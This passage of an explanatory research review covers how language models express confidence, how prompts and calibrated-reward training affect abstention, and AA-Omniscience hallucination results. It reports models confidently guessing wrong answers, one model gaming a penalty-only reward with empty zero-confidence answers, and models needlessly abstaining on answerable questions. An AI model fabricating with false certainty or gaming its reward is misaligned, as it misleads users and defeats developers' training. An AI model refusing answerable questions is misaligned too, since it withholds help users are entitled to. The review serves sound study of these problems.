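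Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Kumaran recorded the activations of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before any prompt mentioned abstaining, and trained simple classifiers on them. One predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Another, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached only 0.66. Shifting the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

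*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split. In all four models tested, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each signal helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other.

These results make it harder to judge whether a model's words match its internal confidence, because a model seems to have more than one kind. If a model states 90% confidence and keeps its answer, the figure may match its readiness to answer even if it does not match its token probabilities. When a model tells the lawyer "Sixty days; I'm 70% sure", the 70% may partly reflect how ready the model is to give that answer. Post-training that made a model more willing to answer might then raise its stated confidence without adding to its knowledge, although Kumaran did not test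 this.

In the reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons where both were available. Kumaran's explanation is that these models work through their uncertainty over a long stretch of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer captures only a small part of it. By the time such a model writes its answer, it may have ruled out the alternatives, rightly or wrongly.

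### How the prompt can reverse a comparison

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal, partly because they measure token probability after different prompts. To isolate this effect, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was right. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability twice, once after the prompt that had produced it and once after the bare question.

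| Average over 20 combinations of model and dataset | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After the bare question, stated confidence looks like the better guide to which answers are right, but after the original prompt, token probability does. The answers were identical, so they can't explain the difference. The better signal changed by a statistically clear margin in 8 of the 20 combinations, and also in 8 when the signals were compared on calibration error.

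Most of the change in AUROC appeared when Kim and Kang added only an instruction to give a short guess, so the request for a probability was not the main cause. The most likely reason is that a chat model responds to a bare question with a full sentence. "Nouakchott" is therefore an improbable first word in a reply about the capital of Mauritania, even if the model reliably names the capital correctly. A low token probability can reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than about the fact.

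The problem is smaller when the model only has to choose a letter. In a multiple-choice version of the test, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.04 on average and never reversed it. All of Kumaran's chat-model results came from multiple-choice questions, so they are less exposed to this problem than studies of free-text answers, although Kim and Kang did not test the same models. They also found the shift in four larger open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, but tested no closed models.

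Stated confidence also has weaknesses. Kim and Kang supplied the answers and asked models only for the probability that each was correct. Models gave a correct answer 11 points more confidence in its standard form than under another accepted name. They gave correct answers only about 6 points more than plausible wrong answers taken from another model, and in 46% of these pairs they gave both answers equal confidence. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own mistake 4 points more than another model's mistake. This resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reported, but Kim and Kang's prompts didn't vary who seemed to have written the answer, so some of the preference may arise because the model already assigned its own answer a higher probability, regardless of who seemed to have written it.

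The prompt can also distort comparisons between models. If a larger model tends more than a smaller one to answer in full sentences, a bare question will make it look less sure of its short answers than a smaller model that replies in one word. Its unhedged statements would then appear unfaithful because of its answer format rather than any doubt. Kim and Kang advise researchers to report the exact prompt they used to read the probabilities, and to give AUROC alongside calibration error.

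### What readers make of confident wording

Readers see a model's words but not its internal confidence. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to those words using a game in which an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Participants could rely on Marvin or choose to look the answer up later. In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's". They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when it expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it hedged. They also relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it used plain statements such as "The answer is", so they treated answers without a hedge as confident.

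Three other groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. For the first group, Marvin expressed certainty only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. For the other two, Marvin gave five misleading replies in the first 20 rounds and otherwise followed the same pattern.

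| Marvin's misleading replies | Good decisions in the early rounds | Good decisions in the later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers given with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers given with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

The first group made good decisions 97% of the time over the whole game. People who had seen needless hedges recovered completely once the wording became reliable, but those who had seen false certainty did not. They also became more likely to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. These were small groups playing a guessing game, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Still, the results suggest that a model's false certainty can make people less likely to heed its accurate hedges.

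A chatbot's tone can mislead people even when it doesn't indicate how certain the chatbot is. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026, Penn State University) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational tone weakening people's usual suspicion that machines lack human judgement. Access to a verification tool made people more sceptical. A faithfulness score based only on hedges would miss the effect of tone, because a friendly reply and a curt one can make the same claim with the same "probably".

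Real chatbots also leave out other kinds of warnings. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the replies to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere.

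Omitting where a rule applies, such as "in England", is different from omitting "probably". The model may be quite sure of the rule, so sampling its answers ten times might reveal no doubt at all. Asking a chatbot the same question every day is a crude version of this sampling test. If the answer changes while the facts stay the same, the chatbot was probably less sure than its wording on any one day implied. The method can't establish this by itself, because companies update their models and the web pages that chatbots consult also change.

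### An experiment that could decide the question

None of these studies measures both a model's internal confidence and the hedges it volunteers, as the dispute requires. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues recorded volunteered hedges but not internal confidence. Liu and Cohan estimated internal confidence but told the models to hedge when unsure. Kumaran measured both token confidence and stated confidence, but asked the models for the stated figure.

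A decisive experiment would use models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, with a copy saved after each stage of post-training. Researchers would ask ordinary questions without requesting hedges or percentages, and sample each question repeatedly to estimate the model's internal confidence in its answers. They would then group the answers by internal confidence and compare the wording within each group. Suppose that, among answers the models give half the time, the small model hedges 40% and the large one 10%. That would support the most worrying form of the first view, because the larger model would express doubt less often at the same internal confidence. If the two hedged equally often within every group, the larger model's lower overall rate of hedging would reflect greater knowledge. If the rates changed between training stages but hardly varied with size, the third view would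 explain the results better.

The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with token probabilities and several prompts, since the confidence measure and the prompt can each change the result. They would also need harder questions for the larger models, because the comparison depends on low-confidence answers and a larger model may give very few of them on easier questions.

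## Whether training can make models admit what they do not know

If training causes models to guess, different training should make them guess less. The difficulty is keeping them useful, because a model could avoid all fabrication by answering every question with "I don't know". Researchers have tried rewarding models for abstaining, but most recent work rewards them for stating their confidence accurately. A user can then choose how much risk to accept by ignoring answers below a certain stated confidence.

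### A calibrated reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and small adjustments make the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

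$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}[R]} = p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The squared gap in the second line is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The table shows this for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, such as "sixty days" in the lawyer's contract.

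| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward for correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A reward for correctness alone does not depend on how confident the model says it is. The calibrated reward does depend on stated confidence, but it still favours better answers. If a model has probability p of being right and states that probability as its confidence, its expected reward is p², which rises with p.

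Without the point for a right answer, a model could score perfectly by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scheme is safe from this problem only if the weight on the squared gap is no more than 1. If the weight were 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score −0.12 on average with its best answer and 0 with a deliberate error.

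Tan and colleagues also connect this reward to the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Averaging that rule over every threshold t, with more weight on the lower ones, gives exactly the calibrated reward. Training on it is like giving the model many tests at once, each with a different penalty for wrong answers.

### What the 2025 experiment found

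Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one of the two relevant ones from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score. The table compares it with a model trained for correctness alone, and with that same model paired with a second model that judged its answers. The HotpotQA test questions came with both relevant paragraphs.

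| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

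The calibrated reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point, so better accuracy does not explain the better calibration. The AUROC also rose from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.69. This is good evidence that the reward improved the model's confidence estimates. Calibration also improved greatly on the other tests, but the remaining error of 0.21 is high, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

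A version trained on mathematics lost more accuracy, scoring 50.9% on other subjects compared with 52.5% for the model trained for correctness alone. When the researchers first gave it worked examples of uncertainty analysis, its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting error.

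Damani and colleagues also tested a reward that gave half a point for abstaining. The resulting model had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, hardly better than that of a model trained for correctness alone. This reward teaches a model only whether its confidence is above or below 50%. It can also discourage the model from attempting hard questions it might have learned from. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the researchers had to tell this model never to abstain to get a confidence for every answer.

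Rewarding abstention may work better when the aim is to recognize unanswerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to abstain and explain what was missing. It abstained more reliably on two benchmarks it was not trained on. It also matched or beat some much larger models that lacked this training, which supports the view that training matters more than size.

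### Models that are already overconfident

The method is harder to apply to a model that has been through post-training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three such models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% will rarely be rewarded for it, even when 30% would have been better.

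*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a calibrated reward. The model remained overconfident in the longest one, where its average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune the method, so this result doesn't show that it always fails.

To remedy this, Wang and colleagues show the model examples with a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own grade (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They used equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. The model learned its confidence from all the examples, but its reasoning only from the correct ones. This preparation cut the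 calibration error of Damani and colleagues' method from 0.31 to 0.18 on subjects outside the training data. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 45.7%, but AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71, so the preparation did more to lower excessive confidence than to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Ranking answers against each other

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the strongest successor so far, addresses that separation directly. It starts from what a user wants to know, which is how many questions a model can answer if at most 5% of its accepted answers may be wrong. Models trained with the 2025 reward tend to give round confidence figures such as 0.8 or 0.9. If a model gives hundreds of answers at 0.9 and 6% of them are wrong, a user who accepts no more than 5% errors must reject them all.

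The CARE method pools 384 answers to 12 questions and sorts them by confidence. For each of several error limits, it finds the confidence cut-off that lets through the most answers without exceeding the limit. CARE rewards right answers above the cut-off and wrong answers below it, and penalises the reverse. Two further rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence values. The table shows the share of questions that each method could answer within the 5% error limit.

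| Trained on | Tested on | 2025 reward | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Other subjects | 12.3% | 23.6% |

Accuracy held steady or rose in three of these comparisons. In the fourth, where a model trained on mathematics was tested on other subjects, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.6%.

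These figures exaggerate the improvement, because a small change in the ranking of the most confident answers can decide whether a whole group passes the limit. Rodriguez and Rohrbach also report a steadier measure, the error rate averaged over every possible cut-off. With training on mathematics, this average fell from 19.3% to 12.5% on mathematics but only from 38.7% to 37.7% on other subjects.

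Coverage on unfamiliar subjects also remains low, at 23.6% for the model trained on HotpotQA. That model got 58% of these questions right, so with perfect ranking it could have answered about 61% within the limit. In a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, the same training reduced coverage on unfamiliar subjects from 7.8% to 5.0%.

### Errors that a model makes every time

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation for why the improvement shrinks on unfamiliar subjects. The researchers trained ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. As with Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), each model made its prediction before answering, through an added output. The researchers then tested the models on whole topics they had kept out of the training data.

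Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between the new output and accuracy was 0.73. Part of the difference may come from replacing a stated number with a direct output.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the models had learned to predict. They compared each prediction with the model's accuracy on the question, meaning the probability it gave to the right option, and with its consistency:

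$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 when the model gives every option the same probability and 1 when it gives one option all the probability. The formula does not depend on which option is right, as these illustrative cases with four options show.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
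|---|---|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | A | 97% | 0.88 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | B | 1% | 0.88 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | A | 25% | 0 |

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, predictions tracked accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medicine, where the test covered different specialties, its predictions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Predictions from models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the researchers tested the models on science and medicine. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency.

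Answers that a model gives consistently are usually right, so consistency is a useful guide to accuracy. But a model can repeat a falsehood it has learned as consistently as a fact, and an accuracy prediction based on consistency will be high in both cases. In the medical test, the trained Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, even on questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option. Training of this kind should help with an obscure birthday, for which the model gives a different date each time, but not with a widely repeated myth. On questions similar to those in its training data, the model can do better because it has learned which kinds it tends to get wrong.

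The experiment covered only small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, and it didn't use reinforcement learning. A reasoning model might catch some consistent errors by working through the problem. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the training target by including how varied a model's wrong answers are and how often it abstains. It reports better calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar question sets. However, researchers can use a training target to identify a consistent error only when they already know the right answer, so the problem remains for questions unlike those in training.

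### Abstaining from questions a model can answer

Training and prompts that encourage abstention can also make a model withhold answers it would otherwise get right. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option reduced average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On one of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 69.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

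The researchers then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions the models had declined to answer. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as proof that they could have answered. This overstates the case, because guessing alone would give 50%. If a model knew some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 66% means it knew only about a third. The models had also averaged 79% on the full set, so they were abstaining mostly on harder questions. With a 66% chance of being right, it makes sense to abstain if a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, but not if the two are equal.

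Other results are harder to explain as sensible caution. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, and one reply called it "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models also described at least 94.6% of their abstentions as cases that nobody could have answered. However, adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions had little effect, and the models chose it between 0.2% and 7.4% of the time. Excessive abstention therefore depends heavily on the type of question, so a low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another.

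### How far a prompt can raise abstention

Changing the prompt takes much less work than retraining, and it can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told Gemma 3 27B to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the first wording, the model abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, and only 34.4% of the time on average at higher thresholds. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of them produced abstention rates above 80%, and one reached 100%.

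Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received evidence that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. When the conversation already showed the assistant confidently stating the claim, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. When a user insisted on the claim, the abstention rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may come from how the study scored answers, because the user asked for confirmation and "I can't confirm that" counted as abstention.

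A higher abstention rate is useful only if most of the answers the model withholds would have been wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt raised abstention, but they doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, training improved calibration far more than prompting did. When the model trained only for correctness was prompted to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibrated reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

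### Unfamiliar subjects and ordinary use

The training experiments mostly used small models, asked short questions and required the model to state its confidence as a number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work on confidence training dealt with single answers, not with whether a model would complete a long task. The experiments also do not show that a model trained to write "confidence: 0.4" on request will say "I'm not sure" without being asked.

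A developer could test this by training two copies of a large model from the same starting point, one with a reward for correctness alone and the other with a calibrated reward. Researchers would then ask both copies ordinary questions on subjects missing from the training data, without requesting a confidence estimate. They would count the wrong answers given without a warning and the right answers withheld or needlessly hedged. Some of the questions should be ones that the model got wrong in the same way every time before this training, since Yax and colleagues' results suggest that the training will fail on those. If the second copy gave far fewer wrong answers without a warning and withheld few right ones, training would have solved much of the problem. If its advantage disappeared outside the training subjects, developers would have to cover each subject separately, and users could not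 tell which subjects the developers had missed.

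## How confident fabrication is measured and whether it falls as models improve

Repeating a test on each new model should show whether training has changed how often models guess, provided the test treats "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy scores don't make this distinction. AA-Omniscience does, and the testing company Artificial Analysis has run it on dozens of models since November 2025. Its results give no single answer to whether confident fabrication falls as models improve, because a model that knows more can give fewer wrong answers in total and still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer.

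### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in law, business, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. GPT-5 also revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy. For instance, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Every question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

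Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer and to be clear if they don't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Because of this warning against guessing, the same models may guess more in ordinary use than in this test.

Another model then gives each reply one of four grades. The examples in this table answer a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place.

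| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" |
| Partly correct | "25" |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

The published definition reserves "not attempted" for replies that give no answer, but the instructions to the grading model also apply the label to a reply that admits ignorance and then names two candidates. "I can't tell from the contract, but it might be sixty days" would therefore probably count as an abstention, while "probably sixty days" would be graded correct or incorrect. The instructions also treat "1.5" as incorrect when the full software version is "1.5.0", so some answers marked incorrect are incomplete rather than invented.

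The test measures guessing more directly than it measures confidence. Models don't have to report how sure they are, and a request for only the answer leaves them little room to hedge. A wrong answer counts the same whether the model was 95% or 30% sure of it.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

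$$\text{net score}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy and the net score have all the questions as their denominator, but the hallucination rate has only those the model didn't get fully right. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is therefore the percentage not fully right multiplied by the hallucination rate. The net score is accuracy minus that number.

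### The first results

At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 39 fully correctly and about 49 wrongly, which is 81% of the remaining 61. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, or about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Both models are now old, but the comparison shows how the measures differ. The last two columns are calculated from Jackson and colleagues' figures, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

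| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest hallucination rate, but when it did answer, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to be wrong. A low hallucination rate means that a model often abstains when it can't answer correctly, but the answers it does give may still be unreliable.

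Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. No model came close to declining every question, since all of them attempted at least 42%.

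### When the two measures disagree

The next table compares earlier and later models on the original questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy comes from a later leaderboard by Jackson and colleagues. Its hallucination rate comes from *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026), a blog post that quotes the June leaderboard. The Gemini figures come from *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and the Claude figures come from Artificial Analysis's September 2026 review of Fable 5.1. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated.

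| Models | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) → GPT-5.5 | 39% → 57% | 81% → 86% | 49 → 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 53% for both | 88% → 50% | 41 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% → 67.2% | 63.6% → 72.6% | 22.0 → 23.8 |

GPT-5.5 gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but it guessed slightly more often when it lacked the right answer, so whether it fabricated less depends on the measure. Users of a general chatbot probably care more about the number of wrong answers. Someone who asks mainly about obscure or unpublished facts should care more about how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer, because it will lack the answer to most of those questions.

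Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on both measures. Its hallucination rate fell by 38 points with almost no change in accuracy, so greater knowledge can't explain the fall. Google doesn't publish the sizes of these models, but a large change in size is unlikely because the price stayed the same, token use rose by only about 2%, and speed fell slightly. This is good evidence that developers can reduce guessing through training.

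Abstention usually removes some right answers along with the wrong ones, as Yona and colleagues' simulation showed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro and about as many right ones. It may have been better at abstaining only on questions it would have got wrong. Or it may have abstained on some questions that Gemini 3 Pro got right and correctly answered others that Gemini 3 Pro missed. The totals don't show which.

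Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on both measures, although it was more accurate and ranked higher overall. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its extra wrong answers offset its extra right ones, so its net score didn't change. Claude Opus 5 was also more capable than its predecessor, but according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

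Published rates for the same model have also changed. The June leaderboard that arrowtsx.dev quotes gave Fable 5 a rate of 48%, compared with 63.6% in September. A later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a rate of about 62% rather than 50%. Changes in the grading, questions or model settings could be responsible. The Fable rates are also harder to interpret because Anthropic's system passes some requests to other Claude models for safety reasons. The safest comparisons use figures published together, as for the Gemini and Fable pairs. The 5-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 is smaller than some of these changes and may not be real.

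### Why the rate can rise without more guessing

A hallucination rate can rise even if a model's approach to unfamiliar questions stays the same. Suppose a model misses 60 of 100 questions. It abstains on 40 because it doesn't know the answer, and it answers the other 20 wrongly because it has learned something false. Its hallucination rate, the share of missed questions that it answers wrongly, is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Its successor learns the answers to 35 of the 40 questions the first model abstained on but keeps all 20 false beliefs. It now abstains on 5 questions and still gets 20 wrong, so its rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%.

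Real models won't divide so neatly, but the direction is plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that the mistakes of larger models were harder for models to recognize. It may also be easier to fill obvious gaps in knowledge than to correct false beliefs. Part of the high rate among the most accurate models could therefore come from which questions they still get wrong.

Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 questions in 100. Those questions would account for a small share of the misses of a weak model that is marked wrong on 80, but a tenth of the misses of a strong model that is marked wrong on 20. The strong model will probably answer them with confidence because it is right.

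A model may also give a wrong answer because it fails to recall a fact it has stored. *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning* (Dickson, 2026) describes research from Google and the Technion which found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the tested facts but could not recall about a third of them without extra reasoning. Whether a fact is missing or just not recalled makes little difference to the person who receives the wrong answer, but it matters to developers because longer reasoning might turn some recall failures into right answers, while abstention would only prevent the wrong ones.

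### The state of the test in December 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the original test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors, and added new ones. The grading model also changed, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Removing easy questions lowers the same model's accuracy and raises its number of wrong answers per 100 questions. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, deleting 30 of the questions it got right cuts its accuracy from 60% to 43% and raises its wrong answers from 20 to 29 per 100. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes questions answered correctly. But new questions, corrected answers and a different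 grader can all change the hallucination rate.

The figures in this table come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57%* | about 12* |
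| GPT-6.2 Astra | below Fable 5.2 | 59% | 12 or more* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45% to 66%* | 4% | about 1 to 2* |
| LFM3-1.7B | unknown | 8% | 8 or fewer* |

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference means it gave 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, which is 57% of the 21 it didn't get fully right. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the rise in accuracy from Fable 5.1's 67% probably reflects a real gain in knowledge. There is no such evidence that Fable 5.2 has become more likely to abstain.

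Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the factual questions it didn't get right, which is a smaller share of all the questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported the figure as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinated. Voss also reported that no model with an accuracy of at least 45% had a lower rate. Carbon's accuracy is therefore at least 45%, and it can't be much above 66%, because its net score would then have put it in the top three.

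Even at the lower end of that range, Carbon does not simply decline every question. Its low rate shows that a capable model need not guess when it lacks an answer. But it answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, and some of the answers it withholds may be right. Fable 5.2 is ahead under the benchmark's own scoring, but Carbon would lead, even with an accuracy of only 45%, if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 3.5 times the credit for a right one.

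LFM3, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8%, lower than Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. This means it gives wrong answers to 8% of the questions it doesn't get right. That is at most about 8 in 100 of all questions, so it must also give fewer wrong answers than they do. It can probably answer very few of the questions correctly and mostly abstains. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. The grading instructions count an empty reply as not attempted, so a very low rate in a small model might partly reflect failures to reply.

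The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, and this now affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Its Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model has 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions. If it learned the answer to one of the 9, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. Its contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but it penalizes the model for learning an answer, which the net score doesn't do.

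### Size among open models

Researchers can study how size relates to guessing only in models with published parameter counts. In the first results, Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. Llama 3.1 405B ranked above Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Two of Nvidia's Nemotron models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also did better than many models of their size or larger. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) still reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy in open-weight models.

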